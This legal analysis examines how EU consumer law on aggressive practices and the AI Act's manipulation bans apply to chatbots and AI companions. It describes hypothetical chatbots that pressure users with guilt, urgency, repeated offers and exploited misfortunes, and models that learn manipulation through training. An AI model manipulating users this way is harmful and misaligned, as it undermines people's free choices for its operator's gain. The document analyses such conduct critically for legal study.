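# Applying EU consumer law on aggressive practices to manipulative AI chatbots

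## The two laws on manipulation and how they are linked

A conversational system is an AI system that interacts with people through dialogue. The term includes general chatbots, shopping assistants on retailers' websites, and AI companions, which simulate a friend or partner. Businesses use these systems to sell products and retain paying customers, and the systems can pressure people during a conversation. Two European Union laws limit such pressure. The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, prohibits businesses from misleading consumers or using aggressive methods on them, whatever the technology. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, bans a short list of AI practices outright, starting with harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people.

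The two laws share some wording, almost certainly by design. Courts and consumer authorities have interpreted the UCPD's terms for nearly two decades, whereas the AI Act's bans are new and have hardly been tested. Anyone deciding whether a chatbot manipulated somebody will therefore want to rely on the UCPD interpretations. How far they can do so depends on which words the two texts share, and on what the EU legislature and the European Commission, the EU's executive, have written about the connection.

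The UCPD is a directive, so each member state has had to write its rules into national law, while the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on how to interpret both. According to the European Commission's *Unfair commercial practices directive* page, the UCPD remains in force but is part of a wider review of EU consumer law on digital fairness.

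### How the UCPD works

The UCPD applies only between businesses and consumers. Article 2 defines a *trader* as any person or company acting for purposes related to its business, or anyone acting in its name or on its behalf. A company that sells subscriptions to an AI companion is a trader, and so is a retailer that installs a shopping assistant built by somebody else. The directive does not cover a hobbyist who puts a chatbot online for fun. The chatbot itself cannot be a trader, because only a natural or legal person can be one, but on the natural reading of the definition its messages count as the conduct of the business that runs it.

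A *commercial practice* is anything a trader does, omits or communicates in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product, which includes services. A shopping assistant's warning against buying a laptop without the extended warranty is a commercial practice. A companion character's plea to a subscriber not to cancel also counts, because Article 3 extends the UCPD to the time during and after a transaction. If the same character urges the user to vote for a particular party, without any link to a product, the UCPD does not apply.

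The last of these definitions is of a *transactional decision*, which is a consumer's decision whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it or get rid of it, or to exercise a contractual right over it. Deciding to do nothing also counts, so the subscriber who reads the companion's plea and lets the subscription run for another month has taken a transactional decision. On the wording alone, it is harder to say the same of a user who only keeps chatting for another hour, because the definition does not list using a product.

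Within that boundary, the EU legislature arranged its prohibitions from general to specific. The general clause, in Article 5, prohibits a practice if it meets two requirements. First, the trader must have fallen short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care expected under honest market practice or good faith in the trade. Second, the practice must materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or be likely to. The average consumer is a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect.

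Articles 6 and 7 deal with misleading practices. Article 6 covers false statements and true ones presented in a way that deceives. Article 7 covers omissions, including a trader's failure to disclose a commercial purpose that is not clear from the context. A companion chatbot that recommends a brand of headphones in the tone of a friend, while its operator takes a commission, may breach Article 7.

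Articles 8 and 9 deal with aggressive practices. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, if it thereby significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct (or is likely to), and if it leads the consumer to a transactional decision that would otherwise have gone differently. Undue influence is the form that matters most for software, which cannot use physical force. Article 2(j) defines it as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, with or without any threat of force, so as to limit significantly the consumer's ability to decide in an informed way. Article 9 then lists what an assessor must take into account:

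- the timing, place, nature and persistence of the practice;
- threatening or abusive language or behaviour;
- the exploitation of a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement, where the trader knows of it;
- onerous or disproportionate obstacles to exercising contractual rights, such as cancelling or switching;
- threats of action that the trader could not lawfully take.

The legislature wrote this list with salesmen and debt collectors in mind, but several entries apply easily to chatbots. A chatbot can be persistent at no cost, it can make it harder for a subscriber to cancel, and people tell it about their misfortunes.

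Annex I is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. According to recital 17 of the directive, these are the only practices that an authority can deem unfair without a case-by-case assessment. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law that give the reasons for it.) One entry prohibits direct exhortations to children to buy, so a chatbot that tells a ten-year-old to purchase a costume for its avatar breaks this rule whether or not the child obeys.

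It therefore makes sense for an authority to work through the directive in reverse order, checking the blacklist first, then Articles 6 to 9, and then the general clause for any practice not already covered. Under Article 11, a court can order a trader to stop a practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader acted intentionally or negligently.

### What Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the AI Act prohibit

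The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days after that date the Commission published its interpretation of them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the Guidelines for short, break Article 5(1)(a), the ban on harmful manipulation, into four conditions:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
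2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do so by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, with the result that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to the person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

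All four conditions must be met at once. The Commission also requires a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distortion, to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, counts that link as a fifth condition, which seems more candid.

The first condition is easy to meet. It covers both the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. The maker of a shopping assistant and the shop that runs it can therefore each be responsible.

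The condition on techniques is harder to apply, because the AI Act does not define subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. In the Guidelines, the European Commission describes subliminal techniques as stimuli too brief or subtle for a person to notice, such as images flashed during a video. These are unlikely in an ordinary text chat. Purposefully manipulative techniques are more relevant to chatbots. The Commission describes them as designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. Tailoring a persuasive message to an individual's personal data can qualify. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people.

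The Commission reads the ban as covering manipulation that no person intended. A system may have learned to manipulate from training data full of manipulative text, or from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly and can therefore reward manipulating the raters. The ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures. It also generally does not cover a chatbot that simply gets facts wrong, provided that the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health. This reading is hard to reconcile fully with the word "purposefully" in the ban, which a court could interpret more strictly than the Commission does.

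Article 5(1)(b), the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, has the same opening condition and nearly the same condition on harm. The system must exploit a vulnerability that a person has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it need not use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The overview in *Prohibited practices*, a web page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, wrongly lists such a technique as a condition of this ban. The condition on distortion leaves out the impaired ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains in paragraph 113 of its February 2025 text that these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

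### The wording side by side

The two laws are most alike in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act and Article 2(e) of the UCPD, which defines what it means to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour.

| Element | UCPD, Article 2(e) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | "using a commercial practice" | subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" |
| Distortion | "materially distort the economic behaviour" | "materially distorting the behaviour" |
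| Whose behaviour | "of consumers" | "of a person or a group of persons" |
| Impairment | "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision" | "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" |
| Result | "a transactional decision" | "a decision" |
| Comparison | "would not have taken otherwise" | "would not have otherwise taken" |
| Harm | none | "significant harm", caused or reasonably likely |

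The drafters of the AI Act took from consumer law the idea that a practice appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to decide differently. They even kept the word "appreciably". Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), a law firm's overview from that spring, reproduces a draft that already contains the phrase, so it was added while the law was still being negotiated. The European Parliament widened the ban in other ways. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission had proposed to cover only subliminal techniques and only systems intended to change behaviour. Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and distortion that a system causes without being intended to.

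The AI Act omits the UCPD's terms "economic", "consumer" and "transactional", which all relate to commerce, so it applies to parts of life that the UCPD does not cover. A chatbot that persuades someone to follow an extreme diet or commit violence may distort behaviour under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act even if no one has bought anything.

The UCPD is broader than the AI Act's ban in two respects. Under its general clause, any commercial conduct can be the means of distorting a consumer's behaviour, while Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act requires one of the techniques it lists. The UCPD also sets no threshold of harm. Chiara Pappalardo (2025) concludes in *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* that a trader who uses AI to mislead or pressure a consumer into an economic decision they would not otherwise have made infringes consumer law, even where the AI Act's ban does not apply for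 lack of significant harm.

The two laws also use "likely" slightly differently. The UCPD prohibits practices that distort a decision or are likely to. In the AI Act, "reasonably likely" applies to the harm but not to the distortion. The European Commission closes this gap in paragraph 84 of the Guidelines, where it states that the effects on behaviour need not have fully materialised and gives consistency with consumer protection law as the reason. This interpretation lowers what an authority has to prove.

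For a chatbot that applies pressure, it matters at least as much that the drafters of the AI Act did not copy the UCPD's test for aggressive practices. The text they copied comes from Article 2(e), which belongs to the UCPD's general clause. The test for aggressive practices, in Article 8, requires a significant impairment of freedom of choice or conduct. The definition of undue influence is closer to the copied text because it mentions the ability to make an informed decision, but it also requires that the pressure limit that ability "significantly". So if the case law on aggressive practices carries over to the AI Act, it does so because the two laws address the same kind of conduct, not because the wording was copied. The Commission's wording in its Guidelines encourages that view. The Commission explains appreciable impairment as a substantially reduced ability to decide, associates material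 distortion with "a degree of coercion, manipulation, or deception", and describes Article 5(1)(b) as protecting children, older people and people with disabilities from "harmful undue influence".

### Recital 29 and the Guidelines

The legislature linked the two laws in the preamble to the AI Act. The passage, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, describes the bans on manipulation and exploitation as "complementary" to the UCPD. It adds that unfair commercial practices causing economic or financial harm to consumers remain prohibited whether or not a trader uses AI to carry them out.

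The word "complementary" establishes that the AI Act does not displace the UCPD, so a trader cannot defend itself against a consumer authority by arguing that the AI Act does not ban its chatbot. The word does not establish that shared terms have the same meaning in both laws, although complementary laws work better if they do. The recital also describes the unfair practices in question as prohibited "under all circumstances". This could mislead, because the UCPD uses almost the same expression for the practices on its Annex I blacklist. The recital can hardly have added every unfair practice to that blacklist, and the sensible reading is that the prohibition applies whatever technology the trader uses.

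According to the recital, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the applicable law. That law includes the UCPD, so consumer law also matters to this assessment. A trader whose chatbot infringes the UCPD cannot rely on this part of the recital, but the infringement does not by itself prove a breach of the AI Act.

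A recital has no binding force by itself, but it guides judges and officials when they interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended AI Act, explains. Recital 29 is therefore good evidence of what the legislature intended, but it cannot add a condition to Article 5 or remove one.

The Guidelines are more explicit but have less authority. In paragraph 80, the European Commission writes that EU consumer protection law, and the UCPD in particular, "may constitute a valid source of inspiration" for interpreting material distortion of behaviour. This wording is cautious and concerns only one concept from the third condition. The Commission nevertheless goes on to adopt the consumer-law rule that a likely effect on a decision suffices. In paragraph 81, it adapts the average consumer into an "average" individual, reasoning that the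 AI Act complements the UCPD and that the two need to be applied consistently. In paragraph 136, it finds the objectives of the laws closely aligned, but notes that the AI Act protects people outside commerce and sets a threshold of harm that consumer law lacks.

The European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes the Guidelines as non-binding and reserves authoritative interpretation for the Court of Justice. The February document approved the content of a draft, and the Bundesnetzagentur notes that versions in all the EU's official languages have been available since 29 July 2025. The Commission has also promised to review the text regularly, so its position may change.

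In practice, the Guidelines will probably have more influence than their formal status suggests. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* expects them to persuade authorities and courts, and the Bundesnetzagentur has already based its account of the bans on them. National officials applying a new law with steep fines have good reason to follow the only official reading available. The Court of Justice has less reason to, but even if it disregarded paragraph 80, the copied phrases and recital 29 would remain, and they are better arguments for looking to the UCPD. Those arguments support borrowing the meaning of an appreciably impaired decision, but they give much less support for importing the whole law of aggressive practices.

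### Whether anyone has applied the bans to manipulation

National authorities have had the power to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025. The opening article of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written early in 2026, reported that no authority had yet announced any enforcement or other regulatory action on the prohibited practices. There was therefore no known decision at that point on a chatbot or any other system under Article 5(1)(a) or (b), and both bans had to be interpreted from the text, the recital and the Guidelines.

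The slow start is partly institutional. The same article describes enforcement as highly scattered, with several authorities in one country often sharing the list of bans. In July 2026 the legislature acknowledged delays in setting up national governance, in the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act. The regulation adds bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, points out that the regulation does not suspend or postpone the existing bans.

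### The order of questions

Neither law prescribes which to apply first. Starting with the UCPD saves work because the two laws overlap, so most of the UCPD analysis can be reused under the AI Act.

1. Do the laws apply? For the UCPD the assessor looks for a trader, a commercial practice and a transactional decision. For the AI Act a provider or deployer must have placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it. A chatbot with nothing to sell can fail the UCPD's test and pass the AI Act's.
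2. What did the system do to the person? Unless the blacklist settles the matter, the assessor asks under Articles 8 and 9 of the UCPD whether the trader exploited a position of power to apply pressure. Under the AI Act the assessor looks for a manipulative or deceptive technique, or for the exploitation of a listed vulnerability.
3. Through whose eyes should the assessor judge the conduct? The usual answer is the average consumer, but the average member of a vulnerable group can take that place, and the Commission allows for specific individuals under the AI Act.
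4. Did the conduct lead the person to a different decision, or was it likely to?
5. Did significant harm follow, or was it reasonably likely to? Only the AI Act requires this. If the answer is no, its bans drop out and the UCPD can still apply.
6. Which law should the case proceed under, and before which authority? Where a practice meets the conditions of both, the European Commission accepts in paragraph 135 of the Guidelines that authorities may enforce both.

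## Testing for undue influence: the Court of Justice's criteria

If no entry on the UCPD's blacklist covers a chatbot's pressure on consumers, an authority will usually have to show undue influence to treat it as an aggressive practice. Article 2(j) defines undue influence by three elements: the trader exploits a position of power, applies pressure, and significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

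Pressure separates an aggressive practice from a misleading one. According to the Max-EuP 2012 encyclopedia entry *Commercial Practices, Aggressive*, the rules on misleading practices protect the basis of a consumer's choice, and those on aggressive practices protect its freedom. A shopping assistant that gives a false battery life for a laptop undermines the basis of the choice, while one that repeats a true sales pitch until the customer gives in interferes with the customer's freedom to choose.

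The Article 9 factors, such as persistence and the exploitation of a misfortune, help an authority decide whether undue influence has occurred, but they are not extra conditions. Scholars disagree about whether an authority may look beyond them. Esposito and Ferreira (2024), in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, argue that it may, because the Court of Justice has relied on a consumer's discomfort and confusion, which Article 9 does not mention, and has not worked through every factor. They are probably right, although Article 9 does list the "nature" of a practice, which is broad enough to cover discomfort and confusion.

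### A signature while the courier waits

Most of what the Court of Justice has decided about undue influence comes from *Orange Polska* (C-628/17). Hacker and Kas (2019), in *European Union Litigation*, describe it as the first judgment to clarify aggressive practices in a case of alleged undue influence. Customers of a Polish telecommunications company ordered a contract, or a change to one, through its online shop. A courier then brought the documents and waited while the customer signed them and declared that they had read and accepted the contents. *AG Campos Sánchez-Bordona's opinion on Orange Polska* (2019), a post on a European consumer law blog, explains that customers who did not sign on the spot had to visit a shop or place a new order.

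The Polish consumer authority considered the practice aggressive because customers could not freely study what they were signing, and ordered the company to stop. Two courts found for the company. The Polish Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice whether, and under what conditions, such a practice is aggressive.

The practice matched no blacklist entry, so it did not count as aggressive in all circumstances, and the Court had to explain what undue influence is. Orange Polska had argued that it had used no illegal influence and therefore no undue influence. The Advocate General, an adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide, rejected that argument, and the Court adopted his definition. Paragraph 33 of the judgment defines undue influence as influence that "actively entails", through a certain degree of pressure, "the forced conditioning of the consumer's will". Such influence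 need not be unlawful in itself, so a trader gains little by showing that each of its chatbot's messages was lawful on its own.

The rest of the judgment was more favourable to the company. In Hacker and Kas's account, the Court held that the practice is not aggressive if customers had the opportunity to read the standard terms before the courier came. The national court must check whether the website or the telephone call gave them enough information to choose freely. Even if they never had access to that information, the authority must still identify conduct by the trader that amounts to undue influence. Asking for a final decision without leaving time to study the documents is not enough. Similarly, the Court held in *Compass Banca* (2024) that offering a loan and an unrelated insurance policy together is not aggressive in itself.

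The outcome would have been different if the courier had also pressured the customer in a way that significantly impaired their freedom of choice. The Court gave examples in paragraph 48. The courier might say that customers who sign later will get worse terms, or that delay could lead to contractual penalties or a suspended service. He might also say that his employer could give him a bad assessment if the customer refuses to sign.

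*ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019), a post on the same blog, calls this approach restrictive and objects that the judgment does not clarify how much pressure a consumer should be able to withstand. The objection is fair, but the Court's examples are still useful. A shopping assistant that sets out the terms of a phone contract and asks whether it should place the order now does no more than the courier did. If it adds that the customer will pay more after closing the chat, the trader's conduct is close to the Court's first example.

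The Court cannot have meant that every real deadline is aggressive, since shops hold sales that end on a given day. The blacklist already prohibits false deadlines. A real deadline probably becomes a problem when the chatbot uses it to pressure the customer, for instance by mentioning it each time the customer hesitates.

The Advocate General's advice to couriers could also apply to chatbots. He thought that a courier should not insist on an immediate signature, should not hint at penalties or worse terms, and should offer to come back another day. He expected more of couriers with links to the trader, who should also be able to answer questions, and this stricter standard fits a trader's chatbot. He also distinguished online shoppers, who choose when to visit a website and can take their time, from people who receive a telephone call, which often surprises them and finds them passive. A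 shopping assistant that waits on a web page resembles the website, while a companion that sends the first message resembles the telephone call. The Court did not adopt this advice as a set of rules, but a trader that followed it would probably run little risk of breaching Article 8.

### Silence, default charges and repeated messages

In *Wind Tre* (2018), which preceded *Orange Polska*, the Court could have decided whether a trader can exert undue influence merely by keeping quiet, but it did not. Two mobile operators, Wind and Vodafone, had sold SIM cards in Italy with voicemail and internet access already switched on. Users paid for these services unless they asked the operator to deactivate them, and the operators had not told them beforehand that the services existed or what they cost. Some phones connected to the internet without their owners' knowledge. The Italian competition authority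 fined Wind €200,000 and Vodafone €250,000 for aggressive practices. On appeal, the Italian Council of State asked the Court whether a failure to inform, with no other conduct, could be undue influence, and whether the practice was "inertia selling", the blacklist's term for demanding payment for something the consumer did not ask for.

The Court answered only the question about the blacklist and found it unnecessary to examine Articles 8 and 9. It reasoned that consumers have asked for a service only if they chose it freely, and that a free choice requires clear and adequate information, including the price. Buyers who knew neither that the services were active nor what they cost had not made such a choice, even though some had deliberately dialled their voicemail and users could have switched the services off. The practice was therefore inertia selling, provided that the Italian court confirmed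 the facts.

According to the Court of Justice's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Joined Cases C-54/17* (2018), the Advocate General proposed that saying nothing about preinstalled services is not unfair if the user already knew the terms of access and the cost.

*Wind Tre* is therefore a strong precedent on default charges but offers little support for a finding of undue influence. A companion app that switches on paid voice calls for every new user, without stating the price, would be in much the same position as the operators. The trader could not defend itself by arguing that the user tapped the call button or could have turned the calls off in the settings. An assistant that orders and bills for goods the user did not request raises the same problem. But if the only complaint is that a chatbot did not disclose something, *Orange Polska* suggests that the omission is not undue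 influence. The authority would do better to rely on Article 7, which covers misleading omissions.

A separate blacklist entry prohibits persistent and unwanted solicitations by telephone, fax, email or other remote media. The Court interpreted it in *StWL* (C-102/20) in 2021. An electricity supplier, eprimo, had paid for advertisements that appeared in the inboxes of people with free email accounts, among their real emails, and looked much like them. A competitor, StWL, sued, and the German Federal Court of Justice asked whether this was direct marketing by email, for which EU privacy law requires prior consent, and whether the blacklist entry covered it.

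The Court answered yes to the first question and gave a conditional yes to the second. Inbox advertising is a persistent and unwanted solicitation if the advertisements appear frequently and regularly enough and the user did not consent to them beforehand. The German court had to decide whether the facts met these conditions.

Push notifications from a companion app that offer a paid upgrade every evening fit this ruling well. They arrive by a remote medium, on a screen where people also receive messages from friends. The comparison is weaker for an offer made inside a conversation that the user opened, because that contact is harder to call unwanted. It becomes stronger if the user has asked the chatbot to stop making offers and the chatbot continues. Where the entry applies, the authority need not prove power, pressure or any effect on a decision, so it should check the entry before turning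 to Article 2(j).

### Where the power in a conversation comes from

None of these judgments explains what a position of power is. In *Wind Tre*, the Court of Justice remarked that the UCPD assumes the consumer is the weaker party, particularly in knowledge, and that mobile telephony involves a major imbalance of information and expertise. If that general weakness were enough, every trader would hold a position of power, and only the word "exploiting" would limit which traders meet the requirement of "exploiting a position of power".

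The examples in *Orange Polska* suggest that the Court requires little power for a finding of undue influence. A company that can impose penalties or suspend a service has power over its customer in the ordinary sense. But the Court also included a courier who worries about his performance assessment, though he has no power over the customer beyond a claim on their sympathy.

A chatbot can give a trader power over users through what they tell it. Someone who asks a budgeting chatbot for help with overdue rent has told the trader when a loan offer will be hardest to refuse. Esposito and Ferreira cite work by Natali Helberger and colleagues on "digital asymmetry", the imbalance between traders and consumers online, which has relational, architectural and data-driven causes. The budgeting chatbot combines all three, since the trader has the user's trust, designs the interface and holds the data.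 Because holding such information is not in itself exploitation, the authority would need evidence that the system used it to press the user, such as the operator's instructions to the model or a comparison of the messages that different users received.

Power can also come from the system's role. People rely on an adviser because they cannot easily check the advice. Poor advice is usually a matter for the rules on misleading practices, but a shopping assistant that tells a hesitant customer that no responsible parent would refuse the extended warranty is using its standing as an adviser to press them. With an AI companion, the trader also controls the character and its record of the conversations, which the user may have come to value. If the user cannot take these to a competitor, the trader can threaten to remove them. This ability looks more like power in the ordinary sense than an advantage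 in information does.

A complaint about a single message from a shopping assistant will often fail because the user can close the window, whereas a courier is standing at the door. This objection is less convincing for a companion chatbot that a person talks to every day, because the attachment that gives the trader its power also makes the window hard to close.

### Guilt, urgency and obstacles to leaving

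The Court's example of the courier who mentions his assessment is the closest it has come to addressing emotional pressure by a chatbot. The courier makes the customer feel responsible for what happens to him, without threatening the customer or misstating the terms. *ECJ in Orange Polska* points out that the example resembles a blacklist entry on telling consumers that somebody's job or livelihood is at risk if they do not buy. A companion chatbot's message that it will be lonely, or cease to exist, if the user cancels works in the same way. The blacklist entry does not literally cover this message, since software has no livelihood, but Article 8 can. The Court's example settles that guilt is a form of pressure, though a trader might still argue that the average consumer knows the character has no feelings to hurt.

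Persistence matters under Article 9 even if the blacklist entry on solicitations does not apply. A chatbot can make the same request in five different ways within a minute, adapting each version to the customer's last objection, whereas a human salesman who asks five times risks annoying the customer and wasting his own time. An authority should therefore read the conversation as a whole, because a message that is harmless by itself may repeat a request the customer has already refused several times.

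Abusive language is easy to recognise but can be hard to link to a sales practice. Some users ask their companion to play a jealous or cruel character, and insults in that role may have nothing to do with a product. If the character becomes abusive when the user mentions cancelling, the link is clear. The factor on unlawful threats would cover, for example, a billing chatbot that threatens to publish a customer's private conversations unless they pay.

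The factor on misfortune applies only to a misfortune "of which the trader is aware". A user may tell a companion chatbot about a bereavement without any employee of the trader reading the message. If awareness required a human reader, a trader could escape this factor by fully automating its sales, which would be an odd result. The better view is that a trader is aware of information that its own system stores and uses to write the next message, but the Court has not ruled on this in any of the judgments discussed here. Misfortune also bears separately on whether a person counts as vulnerable.

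The Article 9 factor on obstacles covers only obstacles to exercising contractual rights, such as cancelling. It applies to a chatbot that answers each request to cancel with a new question, or keeps returning the customer to the start of the conversation. It does not apply to a companion chatbot that produces pleas to stay for five more minutes, because ending a conversation is not the exercise of a contractual right. Such pleas can still count as part of the nature and persistence of the practice, but the authority must then connect them to a transactional decision.

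Pressure of any kind is undue influence only if it *significantly* limits the user's ability to decide. A single plea that the user can dismiss with a tap will seldom be enough. *Orange Polska* gives no measure for borderline cases, so national authorities have had to find their own when judging apps and websites.

### Influence that the user does not feel as pressure

In the Court's examples, the customer hears and understands every remark. Much of what a chatbot can do is less visible. A companion chatbot may detect that a user spends more money late at night and make its offers then. A shopping assistant may mention the most profitable product first and describe it in warmer terms. The user sees a pleasant message and feels no pressure. The main dispute about Article 2(j) is whether this can be undue influence.

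Philipp Hacker argued in a 2021 article on manipulation by algorithms that manipulation cannot be undue influence, because it is a form of deception and lacks the pressure that undue influence requires. Esposito and Ferreira quote his central point that "one cannot be pressured without noticing it".

The Court's language in *Orange Polska* supports him well. The Court wrote of "forced" conditioning of the will, achieved through pressure, and of conduct that makes a consumer "feel uncomfortable". The structure of Article 2(j) also supports him. The definition already requires that the consumer's ability to decide be significantly limited, so if anything with this effect counted as pressure, the legislature could have left out the word "pressure".

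Esposito and Ferreira defend the opposite view. They write about "hyper-engaging dark patterns", their term for interfaces such as infinite scroll and personalised feeds that draw on user data and psychological weaknesses to keep people online for longer. They concede that Hacker's point is convincing at first glance, but offer several replies.

One linguistic argument for a broader reading is that some social scientists use "pressure" to cover any manipulative practice, so the ordinary meaning is not the only one available. This argument is weak because the Court gave the word its own interpretation without drawing on social science.

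A better reply is that a person can notice pressure without noticing the manipulation behind it. Customers who read that only two rooms are left at a hotel feel the urgency, but they may have no idea that the message exploits a tendency to overvalue scarce things. Hacker's principle, properly applied, requires only that they notice the pressure. This matters for chatbots because they work mostly through words that the user reads. A user who feels guilty or hurried is under pressure in the ordinary sense, whether or not they could explain the technique.

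Esposito and Ferreira go further and suggest that even an interface that makes the designer's preferred option more prominent applies some pressure, without users being aware of it. This is difficult to accept, because every shop puts some goods at eye level. If that counts as pressure, the concept does not distinguish an aggressive trader from any other.

Esposito and Ferreira's remaining arguments concern the purpose and context of the UCPD. They think the phrase "even without using or threatening to use physical force" suggests that undue influence is a broad concept, and they stress that people value the directive for covering practices its drafters had not imagined. The Court often prefers the reading that protects consumers better. Esposito and Ferreira also think the UCPD should keep pace with more recent EU laws on digital services and digital markets, which protect people's decisions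 from manipulative interface design. They add that the Commission's guidance on the UCPD and most of the academic literature associate undue influence with manipulation.

These arguments have some merit but are not sufficient. The phrase about physical force widens the kinds of pressure that count, but pressure is still required. In *Orange Polska*, the Court did not choose the most protective reading. Among the newer laws, the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. One could conclude that the legislature names manipulation when it wants to prohibit it, and that it chose a different word in 2005.

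One detail in the judgment, however, helps Esposito and Ferreira more than most of their general arguments. In Hacker and Kas's summary of paragraph 47, the trader's conduct makes consumers uncomfortable and *thus* confuses their thinking, so the confusion follows from something they feel. But in the Court's concluding answer, which Esposito and Ferreira quote, the conduct makes the consumer feel uncomfortable "or confuses his thinking". On that wording, confusion alone is enough, and people can be confused without knowing it. The Article 9 factors support the same conclusion, because timing and the exploitation of a misfortune can both influence a decision without the consumer noticing.

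*Wind Tre* offers some further, indirect support. The blacklist includes inertia selling as an aggressive practice, and the buyers of the SIM cards felt no pressure, because they did not know that they were buying anything besides the cards. The legislature was evidently willing to call an unnoticed practice aggressive. But it listed that practice expressly, and an authority that relies on the blacklist does not have to satisfy Article 2(j).

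A court that follows *Orange Polska* would probably require some conduct that the user experiences as pressing or confusing, but the user would not need to understand how it works. A chatbot's use of guilt, urgency and repetition would meet that test, while the order in which an assistant mentions products would not. A companion chatbot that times its offers for when the user is most vulnerable is a less clear case, and an authority would be wise to look for pressure or confusion in the messages themselves as well.

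This dispute matters less than the literature might suggest, because the UCPD's general clause can also cover influence that nobody notices. Esposito and Ferreira rely on the clause as their fallback. It doesn't require pressure or a position of power, but the authority has to show that the trader fell short of professional diligence.

### Manipulative techniques under the AI Act

The AI Act largely avoids the dispute. Its ban on harmful manipulation requires neither pressure nor a position of power, and paragraph 68 of the Commission's Guidelines covers influence whether or not people notice it. The Commission writes that many manipulative techniques operate beyond conscious awareness and so overlap with subliminal ones. One of its examples is a system that plays background audio or shows images that make people more anxious. A shopping assistant that did this to sell insurance would clearly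 be using a manipulative technique, though it is doubtful whether this would be undue influence. The ban would still require significant harm.

Relying on recital 29, the Commission adds that a person may be aware of an attempt to influence them and still be unable to control or resist it. For example, a subscriber may know that a companion chatbot's farewell speech is meant to retain him but be unable to bring himself to cancel. This is the easiest kind of case under the UCPD, because the subscriber feels the pressure, and his awareness is no defence for the provider under the AI Act. The case law on undue influence is therefore most useful for interpreting the AI Act's ban when people notice the influence but cannot resist it. The Commission does not explain how to tell an irresistible technique from one that a person merely failed to resist, but the examples in *Orange Polska* at least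 show what sort of conduct can overcome an ordinary customer.

Both laws also have to deal with systems that manipulate users although nobody designed them to. A company may train a companion chatbot to keep users subscribed, and the model may learn to do so by making them feel guilty. In the Commission's view, the AI Act's ban can cover such a chatbot unless the manipulation is merely incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions (Guidelines, paragraph 69). The ban can apply even if neither the provider, the deployer nor the system intends to cause harm (paragraph 67).

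Esposito and Ferreira argue that the trader's state of mind is irrelevant under the UCPD. Their best evidence is the Court's answer in *Orange Polska*, which refers to unfair conduct "the effect of which is to put pressure on the consumer". They also cite *Wind Tre*, but it adds little because the Court did not examine undue influence there. Their claim that nothing in the directive's wording refers to the trader's mental state goes too far, because the factor on misfortune mentions awareness. The words "exploiting" and "so as to apply pressure" could also suggest a purpose. Still, awareness is part of one factor among several, not a general condition. A company that trains a model to retain subscribers and keeps the resulting revenue also exploits its position in any practical sense.

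If Esposito and Ferreira are right about intention, the UCPD is stricter than the AI Act in one respect. Its Articles 8 and 9 contain no exemption for incidental manipulation and no defence of reasonable precautions. On the Commission's reading of the AI Act, a provider that tested its companion chatbot carefully but missed the guilt-inducing messages might escape the ban, while a consumer authority could still obtain an order under the UCPD to stop the messages.

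## How national authorities have judged pressure in apps and websites

National authorities have been applying the rules on aggressive practices to websites, apps and games for years. The five cases most relevant to chatbots concern Facebook's data-sharing settings, Booking.com's urgency messages, the item shop in the game Fortnite, TikTok's recommendations and two mobile games from Activision Blizzard. None of them involves a chatbot. A national decision binds only the company concerned, and authorities elsewhere do not have to follow it. But the Court of Justice has left much about undue influence open, so these cases are the best evidence of what officials regard as pressure in software, and the appeals show what judges will accept.

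### Facebook's preset data sharing

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In April 2018 it opened proceedings against Facebook under the articles of the Italian Consumer Code that implement the UCPD. In November it found two infringements, and DLA Piper's *The Italian competition authority fines Facebook EUR 10million for unfair commercial practices* reports a fine of €5 million for each.

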